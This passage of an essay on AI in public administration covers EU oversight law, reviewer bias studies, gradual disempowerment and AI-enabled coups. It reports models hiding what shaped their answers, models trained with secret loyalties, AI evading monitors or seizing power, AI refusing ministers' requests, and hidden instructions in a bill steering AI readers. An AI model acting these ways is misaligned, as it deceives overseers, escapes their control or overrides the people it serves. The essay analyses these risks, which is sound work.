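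An attacker could also create shared errors. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which someone puts instructions into a text a model will read, to promote one view or suppress another. If millions of twins read the same bill, an instruction hidden in its annex could reach all of them on the same day.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. When people want different things, a twin's task is to represent what its owner wants, and the earlier problem of uneven errors matters more.

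### The case for a link to the brain

A twin is separate from its owner, who can read its votes and disagree with them. Some technologists want to remove that separation. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that people will fall behind AI unless they can join with it. He says phones already act as an extension of people's minds, but typing with thumbs is slow. A fast link, in his view, would add a digital layer to the brain, so that AI would carry out a person's will instead of competing with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. Both men run companies that build AI, so they have an interest in presenting its advance as something people can join but not stop.

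Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, thinks another kind of merger has already begun, one that needs no surgery. In his idea of a *global brain*, the internet is becoming the planet's nervous system, with people and programs acting roughly as neurons. In the 1990s he and his colleague Johan Bollen experimented with a small web of pages that changed its own links. When readers often went from page A to B and then to C, the software strengthened those links and added a direct one from A to C. Heylighen expects something similar to happen with problems, with one person solving part of a problem and passing the rest on until it reaches a person or program that can finish it.

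Stafford Beer's design for Chile sent an unsolved problem up to the next level of management, whereas the global brain would have no top level and would pass it sideways. A general could not seize the global brain by taking over one room in Santiago. But if it sent flood relief to the wrong valley, the people who needed the relief would have no minister to complain to. Errors would also spread, because links that grow stronger with use lead later readers where earlier ones went. A thousand visits to a page may therefore reflect the judgement of the first ten visitors. This too breaks Condorcet's condition that people judge independently, even if no AI is involved.

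### What implants can do in 2026

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, while the human brain has some 86 billion neurons. Its first user, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received it in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by intending to move it. At his best he reached about eight bits per second by the company's measure, while its engineers manage about ten with an ordinary mouse. The company had about 20 people in its trials in early 2026. In a separate trial at the University of California, Davis, a man whose illness had made his speech unintelligible could talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation.

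These devices restore abilities lost to injury or illness, but they offer a healthy official nothing that a keyboard doesn't. Most of them decode attempts to move, including attempts to move the mouth. Implants can also work in the other direction, producing sounds, spots of light or a sense of touch, and calming the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but none can give someone an understanding of a tax bill.

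### Control or exposure

A faster link between people and machines would help most where people lose control because they communicate too slowly, which was rarely the problem in the cases so far. A voter needs only one bit to approve or reject a law, and the officer who accepted one target after another was, if anything, answering too fast. They lacked time to think and information they could trust. Two researchers at the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, even though their senses take in vastly more. If that is right, a faster link would mostly deliver information faster than people could consider it.

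Musk could reply that the digital layer would do some of the considering. The person would then receive its conclusions, as the doctors with GPT-4 did, and have to decide which to trust. People can recognise a suggestion on a screen, but if it arrived as a hunch, the person might not know that it came from outside, and would fail Baum and Laux's test of being able to form the same judgement independently.

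A link can also transmit information that its user meant to keep private. In 2025 a team at Stanford decoded some sentences that people with implants had only imagined saying. The team also added a password that the user thinks of to switch the decoding on. Such a safeguard gives the user real control over what leaves the brain, as long as the manufacturer can't change it in a software update.

Users also depend on the manufacturer to keep supporting the device. Second Sight, an American company, made implants that gave more than 350 blind people a limited form of sight. It ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the implants, and some users lost that sight when their devices failed. It is harder for a patient to replace an implant than for an agency to go back to paper when its supplier closes.

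A device that influences a person's judgement is harder to deal with than one that breaks. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man whose brain stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he had run up serious debts. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, lucid but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it on. The doctors switched it off before asking him to choose, so that it would not influence his answer, and he chose to have it on.

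## Laws that require human oversight, and whether oversight works

Lawmakers usually require that a person watch the machine and be able to overrule it. This is simpler than what the Dutch doctors did when they switched off their patient's brain stimulator so that it would not influence his judgement of it. A government can't switch off its benefits software every time somebody has to judge one of the software's decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 probably contains the most detailed requirement for human oversight.

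### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". Companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online guide to the Act, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
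- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

In a benefits office, the overseer would need to know, for instance, that the program often misjudges people with irregular incomes, and would need the power to pay a claim the program has marked for refusal. The developer has to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much a particular system needs.

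Most of these duties concern design, and a developer could largely meet them with clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and an override button. Article 26 separately requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so an official with three minutes per file may be able to override the system but have no time to work out when to do so. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the human in the loop "needs a real job".

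The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, border control, migration or asylum, which are probably the main public uses of the technology.

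### Which government systems the Act covers

The Act lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk, including public services and benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on what a system is for, so an agency can't avoid the duty by having an official sign off the machine's decisions. The guidelines also treat several connected AI agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a developer can't avoid the classification by splitting a benefits decision into steps that each look harmless.

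The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, describes a system much like the Dutch risk model. A program flags benefit applications that look irregular, and a case handler investigates them. The program counts as high-risk even though the handler decides, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefit.

Developers can claim an exemption for systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. A chatbot that gives a case handler the applicant's age can qualify, but one that answers legal questions about the case can't. The European Commission would also exempt a program that summarises medical reports, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a busy handler might read only the summary, and if it leaves out a diagnosis, the exempt program will in effect have determined the outcome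 of the claim.

The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover several of the systems in earlier sections, even if European governments used them. Software that only scores companies' bids for state contracts, as Rama seemed to promise Diella would do, doesn't match any of the listed uses. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems such as Maven. It also excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, because they don't count as AI. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so the Act probably wouldn't have required anyone to oversee the scheme, which claimed money from more than 400,000 people.

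### The Omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready.

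Public authorities get more time to comply for systems they already use. If an agency starts using a benefits system in November 2027, it has until August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. This gives agencies a reason to buy early and put off improvements.

The Omnibus left the duties in Article 14 unchanged but weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

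### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018, whether or not a program counts as AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract or if the person has given explicit consent. A third exception, more important for governments, allows national law to authorise automated decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards.

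An organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 can try putting a person at the end of the process. Europe's data protection authorities have said that this person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an official weighed a score or just accepted it.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA told her only the general method and said the details were a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly"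 on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain.

The court didn't give a threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Dutch risk model is a less clear case, because officials left the benefit unchanged in many of the cases it selected. But selection also delayed new applicants' payments, which looks more like an automated decision.

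In February 2025 the court also clarified what people can ask to know about an automated decision. A phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court said the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data the system had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

A decision with real human involvement can fall outside Article 22, whereas the AI Act makes such involvement one of the conditions for using a high-risk system. Under both laws, the applicant's protection depends on how well the reviewer does the job.

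### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In a review published in 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the machine, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that the policies all depended on people being able to judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence doesn't support this assumption. Reviewers tend to accept an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm, they often make the decision worse or less fair.

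His second objection is that the policies can do harm by making a bad system look safe. A minister criticized over a risk model can answer that an official checks every case. The agency can then keep the model, and if something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision is the obvious person to blame, which protects the people who chose the model. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

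Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to the public, would then review this justification and could reject it.

The Dutch risk model would have failed such a test in 2013, since staff finished it over a long weekend and nobody had checked whether its indicators predicted mistakes. Robodebt might also have failed if its supporters had been forced to publish a legal basis for averaging. The AI Act includes a weaker version of this test. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the likely effects on people's rights and describe their plans for oversight, but they don't have to prove that the oversight works or get the public's approval.

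Agencies would write these justifications themselves, and they have the same reasons to be optimistic as the UAE ministers who sort services into safe and unsafe ones. How well the review works would depend largely on whether the reviewing body has its own experts and is willing to refuse approval. A demanding test for machines could also keep a worse human system in place. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants because they could sew never had to justify their methods. It would be fairer to compare a proposed system with the office it would replace than with perfection.

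### Experiments with faulty and biased advice

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose patients from written cases, with advice from a language model. One group got correct advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on average, and the second about 73%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training of the kind the AI Act encourages did not stop the faulty advice from lowering their scores. The trial was small, and it can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without the training.

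Human overseers also seem to find bias hard to correct. In a 2025 study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a program. They were just as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair program made their choices less biased, though their own prejudices still had some effect. This suggests that fixing the program reduces discrimination more than having a person oversee it.

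Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a stronger effect the same year. They asked 528 people to choose among similarly qualified job candidates of different races. With no advice or unbiased advice, people chose candidates from each group about equally often. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, people followed its advice up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor. Recruiters filling real vacancies might take more care, but they would also have more applications to get through.

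However, three experiments in the Netherlands, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, found no sign that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. This held for citizens and, in the last experiment, for 1,345 civil servants. In one experiment, citizens followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants were tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. So awareness of the danger may help after all, at least while people remember a disaster. The experiments don't show that officials catch many errors, since people can trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still trust both too much.

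### A hypothetical million decisions

Suppose a program makes one million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers look at every decision and catch half of the errors, but they also overturn 0.5% of the correct decisions.

The program makes 10,000 errors, and the reviewers correct 5,000 of them. They also overturn 0.5% of the 990,000 correct decisions, which adds 4,950 errors. The agency ends up with 9,950 wrong decisions instead of 10,000.

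If each review takes six minutes, the agency spends 100,000 hours a year on reviews, roughly the work of 50 full-time employees. That is about one employee for each error it removes. A department that already finds it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop would be very unlikely to do this.

Review is far more useful if the program is worse or if the reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases. The last row of the table assumes that the agency can identify 100,000 cases that contain 8,000 of the 10,000 errors. The reviewers are no better than before, but they do a tenth of the work:

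| | Program's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1% wrong, review of every case | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 9,950 |
| Program 10% wrong, review of every case | 100,000 | 50,000 | 4,500 | 54,500 |
| Program 1% wrong, review of 100,000 doubtful cases | 10,000 | 4,000 | 460 | 6,460 |

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the 5,000 corrected errors were wrongful refusals that would have left families without rent money, and the 4,950 new ones were small overpayments, reviewing every case might be worth the cost. If reviewers instead corrected small overpayments and introduced wrongful refusals, the review would do serious harm. An agency needs to know which kinds of errors its reviewers remove and add, but a rule that only requires review doesn't make it find out.

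A benefits agency could test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to each reviewer's queue, along with files it knows to be correct. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way. Fictional weapons are sometimes projected into X-ray images of real luggage to measure how many the staff miss. If a reviewer approved nearly all the faulty files, the agency would learn, before a journalist or a court did, that the review was a formality.

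### Losing the skill to take over

Reviewers may also get worse at the job over time. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of automated factories and aircraft lose their skills through lack of practice. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators then need more skill than usual, because something has usually gone wrong. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch a system effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

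She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their overseers. If an office wrongly refuses only one claim in 10,000, its overseers get almost no experience recognizing wrongful refusals.

A study of doctors in Poland suggests that skills can fade within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors had performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics began using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

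Officials can lose skills in the same way, and new officials may never acquire them. Someone who joins a benefits office after it has automated its claims will learn to approve recommendations without ever working out an entitlement from payslips. The agency could have staff decide one claim in twenty before they see the machine's answer. This would maintain their skills and provide independent decisions to compare with the machine's, but the agency would have to resist dropping this practice when the queue grew.

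### Administrative law as a model

Governments also have to control human agencies whose work they can't fully check. A legislature that sets up a chemicals agency knows less about chemicals than the agency does, and the agency may start to serve the industry instead of the public. Administrative law is meant to keep such agencies useful but under control. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests using it as a model for delegating to machines. He mainly discusses AI systems that help govern AI, for instance by proposing how capable a model must be before its developer has to test it thoroughly. But the rules he borrows come from ordinary American government, and they make sense for a benefits office too.

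Under American law, Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. A parliament might let software apply the income limit for student grants but decide for itself what counts as income. Caputo suggests that people may need to keep control of some decisions, such as whether to use autonomous AI in the military.

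An agency must also give reasons for its decisions. A judge may not know whether a limit on a chemical is right, but can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and explained its choice. The explanation has to be the agency's actual reason, not a plausible one its lawyers thought of later. Agencies usually also have to publish a proposed rule and respond to the public's comments. If Australia had asked for comments on income averaging in this way, casual workers could have explained why it wouldn't work.

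Caputo thinks people might eventually understand machines better than they understand agencies, because researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning and study its inner workings. He admits that administrative law doesn't fit AI in many areas, but says little about which ones.

The requirement to give true reasons may be the hardest to apply to AI models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may disclose their reasons more often, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove how a model reached its answer. A court that suspects an agency of hiding its reasons can order it to hand over its emails, but a model's real reasons may not be recorded anywhere.

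A second difference is that an agency's rule stays the same until the agency formally changes it, whereas a supplier can update a model overnight. The agency may then start refusing people it would have accepted the day before, without notice or public comment. A law could treat a significant update as a new rule, but the agency would have to test each update to find out whether it was significant.

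Administrative law also works partly because agencies consist of people. Officials care about their careers, can go to prison for lying to a court, and sometimes refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. The law can't threaten a program in this way, so it has to hold the officials who use the program responsible, as the Albanian court's principle does.

Limits on delegation aren't always strong, even for human agencies. In 1935 the Supreme Court twice ruled that Congress had delegated too much power with too little guidance, both times over the recovery law that Higgs used as an example. The Court didn't strike down another law for that reason in the next ninety years.

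Courts are also slow compared with software. Australia had tribunals, courts and an ombudsman throughout Robodebt, and the scheme still ran for four years before the government conceded Deanna Amato's case. To limit the damage, a court would need the power to suspend the whole automated system while hearing the first credible challenge, and the agency would need enough trained staff to keep paying benefits in the meantime.

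## The argument that people lose control gradually

The laws in the previous section protect people only if parliaments want to pass them and governments obey the courts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them there step by step. This could happen even if every machine followed its instructions.

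The argument has four main steps:

1. Institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, money and cooperation.
2. As machines take over the work, institutions depend on people less.
3. Competition rewards whoever replaces people, so one company or government can't stop the process by holding back.
4. When people lose influence in the economy, culture or the state, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the other two.

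Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose its influence for good.

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also look after people because they need them. A mill owner might pay for a nurse because sick workers can't run the looms. If machines run the looms instead, the owner may keep the nurse out of kindness or because the law requires it, but no longer has a business reason to. It is hard to tell how much good treatment depends on this need, because no modern society has existed without it.

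The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks institutions often serve people terribly even now. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more positive about institutions, pointing out that despite wars and pollution, people have on the whole become richer and longer-lived.

Competition can shift work from people to software even if most managers dislike the change. Suppose two delivery companies start out the same size. One keeps its human planners and grows by 3% a year, while the other replaces its planners with software and grows by 8%. After 20 years the automated company has 72% of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 91%.

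Government offices don't compete in this way, since a Dutch student could not apply to a rival office for a grant. Governments face competition less directly, through companies that can move abroad, enemies with faster weapons, and officials whose promotion depends on adopting AI, as in the UAE. This step of the argument is therefore strongest for markets and war. In routine administration, the wish to save money has been enough to make governments adopt machine decision-making.

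The losses can also reinforce one another. The automated delivery company could spend some of its profits on lobbying against a law that protects planners' jobs and advertising that makes human planning look old-fashioned. The planners' union, with fewer members paying fees, could afford less of either. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its point that, until now, customs that left people unable to work could not spread very far, because people had to bring in the harvest. If machines do that work, a culture can become much worse for people and still survive.

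### What a government would no longer need from its citizens

A government that raises €100 billion a year might get €80 billion from people's wages and spending and €20 billion from company profits. If half the workforce stopped working and spending, revenue would fall by roughly €40 billion a year. If machines did most of the work, only €15 billion might come from wages and spending, and €85 billion from the companies that own the machines. The same strike would then cost the government €7.5 billion a year. The companies could threaten to move abroad, which would cost it far more, so the finance minister would have good reason to listen to them first. Citizens would still need schools, hospitals and pensions, and more of them would need an income.

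Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. thezvi doubts that taxes matter so much, and attributes people's influence to what they can do if a government treats them badly, such as strike, rebel or not turn up for work.

Governments' need for soldiers has also given people influence. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam and found it hard to justify denying them the vote. A state that fights with drones needs fewer young soldiers, so it has less reason to consider what young people think of the war.

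Governments also need people to run offices and report what is going on. A minister who wants to cut off a troublesome town's benefits needs clerks to do it, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. Software with access to the payment system could do it in an afternoon. Cameras and data analysis could provide much of the information the government now gets from local officials, and would also help it find protest organisers.

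Governments look after people for reasons besides needing them. They care for severely disabled people who will never work or fight, and ministers have relatives who need care too. But such care developed in societies where most adults were useful to the state and could vote for that care. It would probably outlast the need for workers by some years. Nobody knows whether it would survive a long budget crisis in which the people receiving it had no bargaining power.

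### What oil states show

States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison. A few thousand workers can produce much of that revenue, so the government can do without most taxes. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-producing states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers. One of his explanations is that a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, which weakens their demand for a say in government.

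Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it puts the revenue into a fund under parliament's control. In Botswana, where diamonds have long provided much of the state's income, voters in 2024 removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966, and it gave up power. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Ross and others reply that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil revenue.

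The exceptions suggest that a country's institutions matter a lot when resource money arrives, which is encouraging for established democracies. But Norway still taxes wages and needs nurses and soldiers, and Botswana needed people to count votes. A government with enough oil money can do without taxes, but it still needs staff. Machines might let a government do without either taxes or staff.

The Gulf monarchies also complicate the argument. Their citizens pay little tax and have little control over who governs, yet they get free health care and often a job with the state. Foreign workers, who do much of the work, have far fewer rights. So a government can treat people whose work it hardly needs better than people whose work it needs badly. It can give foreign workers so few rights because it can replace any one of them with another.

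### When people still have enough leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to ask when people would stay better off than they were before AI. In the model, humans and AI divide a stock of resources. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, people bargain with whoever controls it, which could be a government with a machine workforce.

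Suppose this party doesn't care about people. It will then leave them resources only because it would produce less without them, or because they could do it damage if talks failed. For people to stay better off than before, this must be true:

share of resources people need < share of output that depends on them + share of output they could destroy

In one version of the model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, people need a tenth of those resources to live as well as before. A deal that gives them this tenth is possible if 30% of output depends on people. It is not possible if only 4% depends on them and strikes and sabotage could destroy another 3%, because the total of 7% is less than a tenth.

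People might do badly even in the first case. A strong bargainer pays only what it takes to keep people working, which may be less than they had before. If several groups can do the same work, competition between them also lowers their pay. Foreign workers in the Gulf are in this position, and a whole population could be too.

Once people have no leverage, they depend on the other party's care for them. Mohseni shows that the care required becomes almost total as AI grows more powerful, but only if the AI's goals always give it a use for more resources. A government with modest aims could keep its citizens comfortable with a small part of its budget. Mohseni also assumes, without claiming to have proved it, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable.

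One of Mohseni's examples is horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike people, those animals could not vote or own property.

### Whether votes and property would still count

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could tax the wealth that AI produces and give it to people who lose their jobs. Tyler Cowen has objected to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. According to thezvi, Cowen assumes that every AI system will have a human owner who controls it.

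However, people can keep legal power after losing real power. A British monarch could in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that voters would similarly keep their votes and formal authority while automated processes made the real decisions. Each time an institution bypasses people because their judgement is slow and expensive, it becomes less able to use that judgement later.

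Owners could lose control in much the same way. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a company's board rejects its AI's strategy, and the share price plummets because that strategy was much better. The board never overrules the AI again. Thezvi expects owners to let their systems act alone because those who insist on approving everything will lose to those who don't.

Voters might lose their power without anyone taking it, unlike monarchs, who lost theirs to elected politicians who wanted it and had public support. Suppose a party promises to bring back human caseworkers and wins the election. It then finds that the experienced caseworkers have retired, nobody has trained new ones, and only the software can apply the rules. The election was free and fair, but the new minister can't do what voters asked for. Votes are most useful before this point, when parliament can still require ministries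 to keep enough trained staff.

### Whether people would notice and turn back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in scenarios of gradual loss of control, people look on passively while each change reinforces the next. But new technology often provokes resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. The people AI displaces may also be better organised than the machine-breakers were, since many of them are skilled professionals.

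Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, while China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. A permanent loss of influence everywhere therefore seems less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance can fail. In 1812, Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death, and the government sent soldiers against the workers. The screenwriters won partly because studios still needed their scripts. Strikes work because employers depend on workers, and AI may remove that dependence, so strikes are more effective early in the process than later.

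People may also have nothing to protest about at first. Robodebt's victims knew they had a problem when a demand for money arrived. But someone whose permit comes in two minutes instead of three weeks will probably be pleased, and won't notice that the office no longer has staff who could process it by hand. A gradual loss of control could still be quick. Thezvi cites an estimate that the whole process would take five to ten years, which in many countries would leave time for only one or two general elections.

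Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions is not the same as losing power permanently. People can regain control as long as they keep the right to decide and have both a replacement for the machines and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government that automates half its services but could run them by hand next month is much safer than one that automates a tenth and couldn't run that tenth by hand.

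### Whether AI could protect people's influence

One objection that 80,000 Hours lists is that AI may help people deal with the problem. An assistant could read a 900-page budget, find that it abolishes a right of appeal, and put 50,000 affected people in touch with one another by the evening. This would make it easier for people to notice a loss of influence and organise against it. But the ministry would have assistants too, probably better ones, and the 50,000 would still need some way to make the ministry take their objections into account.

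The assistants might also change what people ask for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in real life, treats people as empowered when they see reality accurately, sense what matters to them and act on it. It warns that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone even if the results reflect human values less well. For example, a tenants' group might let its assistant rewrite a demand for lower rents as a request for clearer rent statements, because landlords are more likely to agree to it. Landlords would then grant more of the group's requests, but the group would get less of what it wanted.

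Some people expect well-designed AI systems to refuse to take power away from humans. A system might well refuse to falsify an election result. But most of the gradual loss of control would come from requests such as "handle these claims faster" or "cut delivery costs by a tenth", none of which is obviously wrong. A system that refused them because of the long-term effects on democracy would be overruling an elected minister, which is also a loss of human control.

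Systems that hold back for people's sake might also lose out to systems that don't. In Mohseni's model, suppose a generous type of AI leaves 10% of its resources to people and a selfish type leaves nothing. The selfish type grows faster unless its expected penalty is at least 10% of its resources. If monitors catch one selfish system in five and take 40% of what it has, the expected penalty is only 8%, and the selfish type spreads. The model assumes that systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. At present, however, developers and customers choose which systems to copy, and they could choose the generous type if they can tell the two apart.

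### Whether there is a trend

Nobody has yet shown that citizens lose influence over their governments as those governments adopt AI. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain. *Who's in Charge?* looks at people's conversations with AI, which can't show whether a parliament has become weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki write that evidence for one step in a chain of events doesn't support the rest. Proof that machines are replacing clerks, for example, would not show that voters matter less.

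Comparing similar cities that automated their services to different degrees would test the argument better than simple indicators such as staff numbers, which can mislead. If new councils took longer to change policy in the more automated cities, that would be evidence for the argument.

A defender of this argument could reply that by the time a trend is clear, it may be too late to reverse it. This may be true, but people can say the same about many dangers that never arrive. The risk of acting too late is a good reason to collect evidence and take easy precautions now, but a weaker reason to ban useful systems.

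### When a few people no longer need the rest

A commenter on an online post of *Gradual disempowerment* thinks the changes the paper describes are more likely to concentrate power in some people's hands than to disempower everyone. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine an extreme case, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

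The online summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of machines built to obey one leader might have carried out the order.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where a developer trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve the state. If the army and the police both bought such a model, that person could control both. A few people might also get sole use of systems far better than any human at designing weapons, planning or breaking into computers.

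A coup differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody intends it and gains from it. In a gradual loss, even the presidents and company directors who approved each step might end up with no control. But slow automation could make a coup easier by removing the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part. A coup could also leave everyone without control, including the plotters. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep the systems in check. A system with its own aims could then take power for itself.

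### Why a remedy for one danger can worsen the other

A government could try to slow the replacement of people by allowing only three licensed companies to run the most capable AI systems. Inspectors would have few companies to watch, and the government could limit what the systems do. But someone plotting to take power would need to control only those three companies, or the office that licenses them. Mohseni makes the same point about AI chips. Controlling their supply would give people leverage over AI, but only the group that controlled the chips would have it, and everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill.

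If everyone had the most capable systems, no single plotter would have an overwhelming advantage, but every company and ministry could replace its staff with them and would be under pressure to do so before its rivals did. Nobody could easily withdraw the systems afterwards. Thezvi thinks releasing the most powerful systems without rules would certainly fail to keep people in control.

Davidson and colleagues want several groups to share access to the best systems, auditors to check systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. These measures make a coup harder but don't slow automation, and competing suppliers may even speed it up. Sharing control over a few systems would encourage competition less than distributing many systems. For instance, the army might need approval from the government, a parliamentary committee and a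 judge to activate its most powerful system. Getting all three approvals would take time in an emergency, so this arrangement suits planning and weapons research better than missile defence.

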